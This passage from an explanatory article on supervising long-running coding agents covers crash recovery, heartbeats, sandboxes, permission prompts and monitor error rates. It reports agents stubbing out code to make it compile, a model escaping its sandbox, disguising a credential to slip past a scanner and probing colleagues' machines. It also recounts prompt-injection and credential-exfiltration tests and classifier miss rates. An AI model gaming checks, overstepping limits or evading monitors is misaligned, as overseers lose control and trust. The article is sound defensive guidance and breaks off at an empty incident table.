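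A later version with Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second, it found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, however, and the people who listened to the program's songs thought they were poor.

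These are demonstrations on a few products, and the company that sells the models judged the results. They also don't isolate the effect of the evaluator. In the game test, the planner expanded the request into 16 features, so the two agents weren't trying to build the same thing. Much of the difference in results could come from planning or from spending 20 times as much.

Wilson thinks the complete design mainly suits new projects, unless a team tests and adapts it for an existing one. The billing team would gain little from the planner because its brief already contains a plan. Its comparison script is a stricter check than any model, so the team would need an evaluator only for things the script can't check, such as whether the agent weakened an existing test.

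### Recovering from a crash

A run that lasts all night also has to survive ordinary computer failures. At first, Anthropic ran everything an agent needed in one container, an isolated environment for running programs. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell a fault in the harness from a broken connection, and they couldn't easily look inside because the container often held a customer's data.

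Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, describes a hosted service that keeps the harness, the sandbox and the session log separate. The log records everything that has happened, in order.

| What fails | What survives | How the run continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sandbox | The log and the harness | The harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can ask for a new sandbox |
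| The harness | The log and the sandbox | A new harness reads the log and carries on from the last recorded event |

A new sandbox presumably lacks any files that existed only in the old one, so the agent should still commit its work often. Everything else now depends on the log, which Anthropic keeps in durable storage outside the other two parts. Anthropic doesn't describe how a run would recover if the log failed.

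The log also keeps details that compaction would otherwise remove for good, which matters because nobody can be sure in advance which ones the model will need. If the billing agent's summary leaves out why it added a function on the first evening, the harness can fetch those events from the log and put them back into the context window.

The split also keeps passwords out of the sandbox. The model no longer has to wait for a sandbox before it starts, so the typical delay before its first output fell by roughly 60%.

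A small team doesn't have to build all this. Osmani estimates that a developer can put together a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. In his view, most of what Anthropic and Google have added makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easier to observe at scale.

### The Bun port

The best-documented long run is the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects code with many of these mistakes before the program runs.

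In 11 days, agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into code that passed the full test suite. The work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

The agents had an unusually complete specification. The old code already defined what almost every part of the new code should do. Sumner also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and saved the result as a guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could check both versions.

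He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 50 such workflows ran over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, after which nothing compiled. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify it. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

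The reviewers caught errors in code that had compiled. In one case, the new code passed memory to another part of the program, then freed it while that part was still using it. Sumner had given the reviewing agent only the changed lines and told it to assume they were wrong.

Within two days of the first CI run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and after another day and a half all the tests passed on Linux. Sumner merged the code once the tests passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

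The tests still missed at least 19 faults, most of them caused by code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, code inside a certain kind of check always runs in Zig, but the Rust compiler removes the matching check from the released version, along with any code inside it. One of these checks also added files to the list that Bun reloads when a developer edits them, so reloading broke for some users even though it worked in the Bun team's test version.

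Another fault was unfinished work. An agent had left in a value that a comment marked as temporary. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19 and says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The count covers only known faults, and the new version hadn't had a full public release when Sumner published the count in July. But Claude Code had been running on the new version since June, as Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy.

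Sumner also supervised the agents for most of the 11-day port, watching the workflows, reading their output and changing their instructions. The billing team's two date libraries could produce the same kind of look-alike fault that Bun's tests missed, so the team wrote its month-end tests before the run.

### Which parts a team still needs

Parts of these harnesses went out of date within months. Resets were essential with Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic called them "dead weight" after finding that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. So a team can't rely on a model's name to tell whether the model needs resets.

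With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without that structure, and the evaluator checked the product only after each full build. Anthropic kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious product without it. The evaluator was worth using only on tasks beyond what the model could do reliably alone. Compaction still loses detail, so Prabaker and Wilson continue to recommend written criteria and shared files.

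An Anthropic engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which part had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and examined the effect.

A team can do the same with a few old jobs whose correct results it knows. It runs each job several times with the part and several times without it, using the same model and brief. It then compares how many results meet the acceptance criteria, what the runs cost and how long they took. When the results differ, someone should read the full record of the runs to see why.

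It's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a handful of runs. Suppose a progress file raises an agent's chance of success from 60% to 80%. With five runs with the file and five without, there is a 36% chance that the runs without it succeed at least as often. With 20 runs of each, the chance is still about 11%. The billing team can't afford 40 overnight runs to find out whether it needs a progress file. But the file costs almost nothing to keep, so the team should save its testing for expensive parts, such as an evaluator that multiplies the bill.

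## Heartbeats and scheduled wake-ups

The billing team's agent starts work at seven in the evening. One engineer will check her phone before bed and at breakfast, and she wants to know whether the job is still running and making progress. She could learn part of this from either kind of heartbeat, the automatic signal or the scheduled wake-up.

### A signal that a process is alive

The older meaning of "heartbeat" comes from distributed systems, where many computers share a job and any of them can fail. Temporal is a workflow engine, software that runs long jobs step by step. The program carrying out a step, called a worker, regularly sends a short message to Temporal's central service. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* defines the heartbeat timeout as the longest allowed gap between two of these messages. If the gap is longer, Temporal counts the attempt as failed. It then starts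 the step again, possibly on another computer, if the team has allowed retries.

Without heartbeats, Temporal can't detect a crash until the step's overall time limit expires, and that limit must be longer than the step could ever take. If a team allowed ten hours for a step, a crash in the first minute could go undetected for almost ten hours. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* suggests sending a heartbeat every 10 to 30 seconds and setting the timeout to two or three times that interval. With a heartbeat every 20 seconds and a timeout of 60 seconds, Temporal would detect the same crash within a minute.

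A heartbeat can also carry a small record of progress. In Temporal's example, a worker reads a large file and records its position every 100 lines. If the worker crashes after line 1,050, the next attempt can start at line 1,001 and process only 50 lines again. That attempt may have to start earlier, because workers hold back some heartbeats to reduce network traffic, and a crash loses any they haven't sent. Some lines are processed twice in either case, so the step must be safe to repeat.

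A heartbeat can go missing because the network has failed, even though the worker is still running. Temporal doesn't stop the old attempt when it starts a new one, so two copies of the same step can run at once. It discards the old attempt's result if that arrives after the timeout, but it can't undo anything the old attempt has already done in other systems.

An agent's harness can have the same problem. Suppose the billing team's harness loses contact with the sandbox for two minutes and starts a second agent. The first may still be running, so the second should get its own worktree, starting from the last commit.

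### A scheduled turn for the model

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It made the second kind of heartbeat widely known. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the feature worked in July 2026, before the project rebuilt it:

1. A timer went off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.
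2. OpenClaw decided whether to skip this heartbeat.
3. If not, it sent the model a fixed prompt. The prompt told the model to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats.
4. The model worked through the checklist, using tools if necessary. If nothing needed attention, it replied HEARTBEAT_OK.
5. OpenClaw dropped the quiet replies and sent any others to the destination the user had chosen.

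The checklist was a short text file. The example in the documentation has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, if a task is blocked, write down what is missing and ask about it next time.

Users could also give each check its own interval. A sample file by an OpenClaw user, digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, schedules checks of urgent messages every 30 minutes, background tasks every hour, the calendar every two hours and system health once a day. OpenClaw put only the checks that were due into the prompt, so this file produced 85 checks a day instead of the 192 needed to run all four at every heartbeat. If none was due, OpenClaw skipped the heartbeat without calling the model. A check that didn't finish properly stayed due.

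OpenClaw removed HEARTBEAT_OK from the start or end of a reply, then dropped the whole reply if 300 characters or fewer remained. It would therefore have dropped a short alert such as "HEARTBEAT_OK. Three month-end tests have failed since 2 a.m." The documentation told models to leave the phrase out of alerts, but this safeguard depended on the model following the instruction.

OpenClaw users could restrict heartbeats to active hours, which suits a personal assistant better than an overnight job. With hours of 09:00 to 22:00, a heartbeat could not have caught a fault at 22:05 until 09:00 the next morning. Setting the same start and end time, perhaps to cover a full day, turned heartbeats off completely. OpenClaw also postponed heartbeats while the agent's main queue or a scheduled job was busy. Another setting made it wait for the agent's subagents too, which are helpers that the agent starts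 for parts of a task.

In August 2026 the project moved heartbeats into its general scheduler, as OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* announced. It also stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md, so users with an existing file had to run a conversion command. By November, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* described the old heartbeat monitors as retired. First-time setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation but sends its reports to the owner as a direct message. When there is nothing to report, the agent now replies NO_REPLY. A private note called scratch, attached to the job, replaces the checklist file.

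### Codex thread automations and /loop

OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar wake-ups in their coding tools. OpenAI's *Automations* calls Codex's thread automations "heartbeat-style" wake-ups. Each one returns to the same conversation on a schedule, so the agent still has the earlier discussion. Codex also has standalone automations, which start fresh each time and put their findings in an inbox called Triage. If a run finds nothing to report, Codex archives it.

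OpenAI's documentation gives no expiry date for thread automations. It advises users to write a prompt that makes sense at every wake-up and covers what to do, how to decide whether something is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for help. It also recommends trying the prompt by hand before scheduling it. For automations that run locally, OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) recommends keeping the laptop awake and Codex open.

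In Claude Code, the /loop command repeats a prompt inside an open session. The user can set a fixed interval or let the model choose each wait, from a minute to an hour. The model can wait briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is happening. According to Anthropic, a loop expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

| | OpenClaw heartbeat, July 2026 | Codex thread automation | Claude Code /loop |
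| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Main conversation, or a fresh session if the user chooses | The conversation it belongs to | The open session |
| Interval | 30 minutes by default | Minutes, days or weeks | Fixed, or one minute to one hour if the model chooses |
| End | When the user turns it off | When the user stops it or the prompt's stopping condition applies | After seven days, when the session ends, or earlier if the user or model stops it |
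| Reports | Nowhere by default, or a chat the user chooses | The same conversation | The same session |

A loop waits until the agent has finished its current turn. If a 30-minute loop comes due four times during a two-hour turn, it runs once afterwards and doesn't make up the other three. Fixed loops also start late so that thousands of users' loops don't all call Anthropic's servers on the hour. A 30-minute loop can be up to 15 minutes late, but the delay is the same each time, so the runs stay 30 minutes apart.

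Sometimes it is better to send the model events as they happen than to repeat a prompt. Claude Code can run a script in the background and pass each line of its output to the model as it appears, and a CI system can send a failed build straight to the session. Anthropic notes that the script often uses less text and responds faster than a repeated prompt. Scheduled wake-ups are more useful when nobody knows in advance what the sign of trouble will be.

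### Choosing the interval

A shorter interval catches faults sooner but costs more. If a check runs every m minutes and recognises a fault that began at a random moment, the average delay is m/2 minutes and the longest is m. The daily cost of the text sent to the model is

(1,440 / m) × (tokens per check / 1,000,000) × price per million tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. At 30 minutes there are 48 checks a day. With an input price of $2 per million tokens, and leaving out the model's output and any discount for repeated text, the costs are:

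| Interval | Checks a day | Average delay | Longest delay | 20,000 tokens a check | 200,000 tokens a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | $11.52 | $115.20 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $1.92 | $19.20 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 1 hour | 2 hours | $0.48 | $4.80 |

The amount of context affects the cost as much as the interval does. A check every five minutes with 20,000 tokens costs less than one every half hour with 200,000. OpenClaw estimated that running each heartbeat in a fresh session would cut the input per heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At the same price and a 30-minute interval, that would lower the daily cost from $9.60 to between 19 and 48 cents.

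A fresh session can't draw on the earlier conversation, so the checklist has to include everything the model needs. Using a cheaper model for the heartbeat also saves money, but in a shared session OpenClaw sometimes kept using that model for the next ordinary turn, and the conversation could then be too long for its context window.

The table counts one send of the context to the model per check, but tool calls can raise the cost. If the model calls three tools one after another, the harness sends the growing context four times. Prompt caching, which the table also leaves out, can lower the cost because providers store recently processed text and charge less when a request repeats it.

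Claude Code starts each run of a five-minute loop 15 seconds early, before a five-minute cache expires. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, checking every five minutes with 200,000 tokens would cost about $11.52 a day, compared with $19.20 for checking every half hour and missing the cache each time.

For the billing team, the interval also depends on when someone can act. Checking every five minutes instead of every 30 would reveal a fault 12.5 minutes earlier on average and cost an extra $9.60 a day with the smaller context. This might save some of the agent's time during the evening, but it doesn't help at three in the morning if the engineer won't see the message until breakfast. The team chooses 30 minutes.

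### Stuck, or working on the wrong thing

Suppose the agent spends three hours rerunning the same failing tests on the refund calculations. Its heartbeats continue because the process is still alive. Temporal warns of such "zombie" steps, which look alive but are stuck, and recommends heartbeat timeouts to catch them. But a timeout helps only if the stuck code stops sending heartbeats. If the harness sends them from a timer, they show only that the harness is running.

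Temporal recommends designing heartbeats around the question "How do you know you are making progress?" A worker reading a file can send a heartbeat after every 100 lines. An agent has no comparable unit of progress, because a tool call that achieves nothing looks much like one that helps.

A scheduled wake-up may not catch the problem either. OpenClaw postponed heartbeats while the agent's session was busy, and /loop waits for the current turn to end, so an agent stuck in one very long turn never runs its own check.

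The billing team needs a measure of progress that doesn't come from the agent, and it can use the harness, which already determines which of the job's 11 items pass. Items have been taking about 40 minutes each, so the team sets an alarm to go off if no new item passes for 90 minutes. A difficult item may cause a false alarm, but one in an evening is tolerable.

The agent could also be making steady progress on the wrong thing, such as rewriting the payments code. A second script compares the files the agent has changed with the list in the brief and raises an alarm if any aren't on it. This won't catch an unauthorised action that leaves no trace in the files, which requires monitors that read the agent's actions.

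Neither script needs a model. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the scheduler can run ordinary commands as well as prompts, and a command that ends with an error can trigger an alert. Such a check costs almost nothing to run every few minutes, so the team can save the model for work that a script can't do.

### What silence can mean

In July's version of OpenClaw, silence could mean that all was well, that the program had skipped the check, or that the model had found a problem but its message wasn't delivered. The default destination was "none", so OpenClaw ran the heartbeat, which cost money, but sent no message to a chat app. New installations now send reports to their owner, but older ones may keep their previous setting after conversion.

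The check can also stop along with the work it monitors. In a background session, a Claude Code loop that sets its own pace ends if a wake-up comes due while the process is down, for instance after a crash. The session shows a notice of this only once the process is running again. A loop also ends when it reaches its seven-day limit.

An outside timer solves much of this by making silence a sign of trouble. The agent's system sends a short message after every check, even when nothing is wrong, and a separate program raises an alarm if the messages stop. The timer has to run on a different computer, or the same failure could stop both. It should also watch the channel where the engineers read the messages, because a check can finish without its report arriving. The billing team follows Temporal's advice to wait two or three intervals and sets its alarm at 75 minutes, which allows for one missing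 message.

The timer produces 48 routine messages a day, and people will learn to ignore them. The team therefore puts these messages in a separate channel with notifications off, and only the alarms make a phone ring. Before going home, the engineer also triggers a test alarm to make sure it reaches her.

A record of past runs helps explain why a user heard nothing. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes a history that records separately whether the job ran and whether the whole request succeeded. If a check finishes but its required report can't be delivered, the history shows "ok" for the run and "failed" for the request. It also records a distinct reason for a deliberately quiet reply, so a user can tell it from a lost message.

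The August release included fixes for heartbeat alerts that disappeared without notice and for failed deliveries that the software had shown as successful. OpenClaw also turns off a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs and tells the user how to restart it. Failed deliveries don't count towards the ten, so a job whose messages never arrive can keep running indefinitely.

Temporal's heartbeat check is similarly easy to turn off by accident, because setting the heartbeat timeout to zero or leaving it blank disables the check. A team can test its alarms by deliberately stopping a test run and seeing whether they go off.

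### An agent that reports on itself

In the second kind of heartbeat, the model often judges its own work, which agents tend to overrate. A model can also end its own supervision by mistake. When it sets the pace of a /loop, it may end the loop once it judges the task complete. If it is wrong, the checks stop when someone most needs to look. OpenClaw likewise lets the agent in some scheduled jobs remove a job it considers no longer necessary.

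The agent may also be able to change what it checks. The HEARTBEAT.md checklist was an ordinary file in the agent's working folder, and OpenClaw suggested a prompt that let the agent replace it when it went stale. The newer system still lets an agent edit its own job's scratch, but not the scratch of other jobs.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent asked to keep its checklist short might remove "report any change to an existing test" because nothing has triggered it for weeks. Clearing a finished checklist can even turn the check off, because the Proactive check job doesn't run when its scratch is explicitly empty.

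The billing team can solve this by keeping the checklist and both scripts outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them. The agent can still describe what it plans to do next, since nobody else knows, but the harness should report anything the agent might overrate.

### A message someone can judge in ten seconds

A message such as "Good progress on the migration, most files are done and everything looks fine" tells the engineer almost nothing. She would have to open the run to find out which files are done and why the agent thinks they are fine. At half past eleven, the team's version reads:

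```text
23:30  Date-library job
Last done:  item 6 of 11, late fees, at 23:12
Evidence:   412 of 412 tests pass; 0 invoice dates changed;
            no files outside the list
Next:       item 7, refunds
Blockers:   none
Spent:      $21 of $60
```

A script fills in the message. It takes the last completed step, the evidence and the spending from the harness's records, and the next step and any blockers from the progress file the agent already keeps. The message therefore needs no extra model call, and it goes out even if the agent is in the middle of a long turn.

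An agent reporting a blocker should say what is missing. The engineer would have to investigate a message like "Problem with refunds", but from "can't reproduce the old date for refunds on February 29; left refunds.py unchanged" she can see what the agent found and what it did.

The time on the first line is the quickest sign of trouble. Suppose the 01:30 message still gives 23:12 as the time of the last completed step. The outside timer has not gone off, because messages have kept arriving, but the progress alarm went off at 00:42. If the engineer slept through it and the agent keeps spending at the same rate, it will have spent about $56 by 07:00, most of it since the last item it finished.

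## Setting limits, watching the run and stopping it

The $60 in the engineer's message is a spending cap. Six of the 11 items had cost $21, so the whole job should cost about $39, and the cap leaves room for some difficult files. When the bill reaches $60, the harness stops calling the model, even if nobody is watching the run. A cap limits how much money a stuck agent can waste, but it doesn't prevent damage such as the deletion of a database, which costs almost nothing to carry out.

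### Limits set before the run

A team can reduce the damage an agent might do by supervising its actions or by restricting what it can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, recommends putting the restrictions in place first. Models sometimes misbehave and classifiers miss some bad actions, but a password kept out of the sandbox can't leak from it.

In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A check on whether the agent was obeying its user would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment could have prevented the leak,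 by blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of reach.

Network rules have to account for what an agent can do at a permitted address. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to run. Someone outside the company reported that instructions planted in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's token, a temporary credential with fewer rights than the user's login. The login stays outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and it still works if the token is revoked.

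The billing team sets these limits:

| Limit | Setting for the date-library job | What it doesn't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | The repository, the tests, and last year's invoice dates as read-only files | Bad edits to the code |
| Network | One package registry and the site that hosts the repository | Misuse of those two sites |
| Credentials | A token that can push to one branch and expires at nine in the morning | Anything the token allows until then |
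| Spending | $60 | Damage that costs little to do |
| Approval | A person must approve the merge | A person approving without reading |

The brief also lists actions that need permission, such as adding another package. Nobody will be awake to give permission, so the harness blocks these actions and records each request as an open question.

Limits matter most when an agent can act without asking for permission. Claude Code's cloud routines run without any permission prompts, according to Anthropic's June documentation. By default, a routine can push only to branches whose names start with "claude/", which protects the main branch. A developer can remove that restriction and can also store passwords in the routine's settings for the agent to use, but the billing team does neither.

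Isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer administrators only event logs to retrieve afterwards. Anthropic also found that standard isolation software worked well and that the failures occurred in parts it had built itself. A small team should therefore use an established sandbox instead of writing its own.

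### Why approving every action fails

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that people approve the prompts without reading them.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

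Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the billing team's engineers would. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the stakes didn't change during a session, so they don't easily explain why testers caught fewer commands as the prompts went on.

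People do read some approval requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and there are far fewer plans than prompts to read. The billing team would gain more from approving the list of 11 items before the run than from answering 120 prompts during it.

Many users turn off permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A sandbox is a safer way to reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added one that confined edits to the project folder and blocked the network by default, prompts fell by 84%.

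Experienced users tend to watch the agent instead of approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but turns without approvals may also contain more steps, which would give people more chances to interrupt.

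People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the billing agent has these problems at three in the morning, nobody will be there to step in.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles each action in stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

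1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because people can review them later through version control.
3. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a fast filter answers yes or no. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
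5. If the classifier still objects, it blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that the user has already agreed, and an attacker's text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate scan checks tool outputs for such text and warns the agent if it finds any.

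Anthropic measured how often the classifier was wrong:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full process | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The extra reasoning removes most of the false alarms but misses dangerous actions more often. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

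Later tests found lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study. It also missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into real coding sessions, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Each test used a different set of dangerous actions, so the drop from 17% to 7% doesn't show that the classifier improved.

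Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so this was not a controlled experiment. A model graded the harm.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 720 attacks. None succeeded against the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

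The main risk for the billing team is that auto mode allows edits inside the project without checking them. This includes the payments code, which is in the same repository. The team's own script for checking changed files has to catch any edits to that code.

Auto mode also goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is working without an interface where anyone could answer, the run ends instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks, so a run of several days could end this way without the agent doing anything wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

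### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had earlier disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

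In one evaluation, a model looked for a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only in Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those. Whoever writes the brief should settle this kind of conflict in advance. The sandbox was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

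In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential through steps that could each look acceptable, and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. Better results on these led to safer behaviour in actual use.
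- It trained the model to remember its instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this during long runs.
- It added a trajectory monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

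OpenAI then replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, by July 20, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

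This is weak evidence about how well the monitor works. OpenAI didn't report how many cases it replayed or what share of them the safeguards caught, and it rated the severity of the misses itself. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly.

Some of the low-severity misses were not obviously minor. In one, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no damage only because the command timed out.

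Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the account. But he objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without reducing its tendency to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep getting better at escaping.

Mowshowitz also doubted that forgetting was the real problem and thought the model's goals were overriding its instructions. The scanner case supports him, since the model wrote that it was getting around the block. The pull request case is less clear, because the model had two conflicting instructions and could have lost track of which took priority.

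He also asked how the monitor would recognise behaviour that OpenAI hasn't anticipated. Replaying known failures can't show this. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, so it starts with limited access and keeps the ability to pause. Mowshowitz replies that this works only if each pause leads OpenAI to fix the underlying problem.

### Checking single actions and whole trajectories

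An action check decides whether one step can go ahead. A trajectory monitor judges what a series of steps is leading to.

Suppose the billing agent adds a small function for converting dates and a new test that uses it, both of which the brief allows. It then adds a settings file that makes every test convert its dates with that function before comparing them. The agent hasn't edited any existing test, and each addition looks like ordinary work. But the old tests now correct the dates before checking them, so they can pass even when the service calculates the wrong date.

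A trajectory monitor could detect this, but perhaps only after all three changes were in place. That is soon enough for code on a branch but too late for a deleted database, so irreversible actions still need a check before they run. Auto mode's classifier does use some history, because it evaluates each action together with the agent's earlier ones.

Subagents make it harder to see the whole run. A subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, so within the subagent's session every task appears to have a user's approval. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews everything the subagent did when it returns the result.

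Reading whole trajectories can also be expensive. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions of 500 tokens each, and the monitor costs $2 per million tokens. If the monitor rereads everything after each action, it processes about 250 million tokens, which costs about $500. Rereading after every 50 actions reduces this to 5.25 million tokens and about $10.50, but the agent can then take up to 50 actions before the monitor reads them. Prompt caching would reduce both costs.

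### When most alerts are false

Violations are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose five of 1,000 runs contain a violation, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average it raises 4.5 real alerts (5 × 0.9) and 19.9 false ones (995 × 0.02), so only about 18% of its alerts are real.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

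rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the share of runs that contain a violation, s is the share of violations the monitor catches, and f is the share of clean runs it wrongly flags. With s at 90%, the results for 1,000 runs are:

| Runs with a violation | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2% | 24 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 82% |
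| 50 | 2% | 64 | 70% |

If the monitor caught every violation, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 18% to 20%. Reducing its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 47%.

If the monitor automatically pauses a run at every alert, about 20 of the 24 pauses per 1,000 runs will interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Checking all 24 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about six hours. The paused runs can lose more time than that, because one that stops at one in the morning may sit idle until the workday starts. An automatic pause should therefore preserve the agent's work and let a person resume it with one click. A person should normally check the run before the sandbox is deleted or the job is permanently ended.

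Frequent false alerts can also tire the people who check them. An engineer who finds four out of five pauses unnecessary may start pressing "continue" as readily as Claude Code users press "allow".

A second check can filter the alerts, much as auto mode rechecks what its fast filter blocks. If it dismisses 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones, about six alerts remain, and two-thirds of them are real. But the system then misses 19% of violations instead of 10%.

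Pausing the run whenever a classifier blocks an action would be much worse, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every step. With 500 checked actions and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 87% of harmless runs would pause at least once if the errors were independent. Auto mode avoids this by refusing the action and letting the agent carry on.

The billing team can reasonably pause at every alert because it has few runs. With 20 runs a month and the rates in the first row of the table, it would get a false alert about every two and a half months and a real one about once a year.

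### How long unauthorised actions went unnoticed

Several incidents in 2026 came to light days or months after the agents had acted:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Time unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
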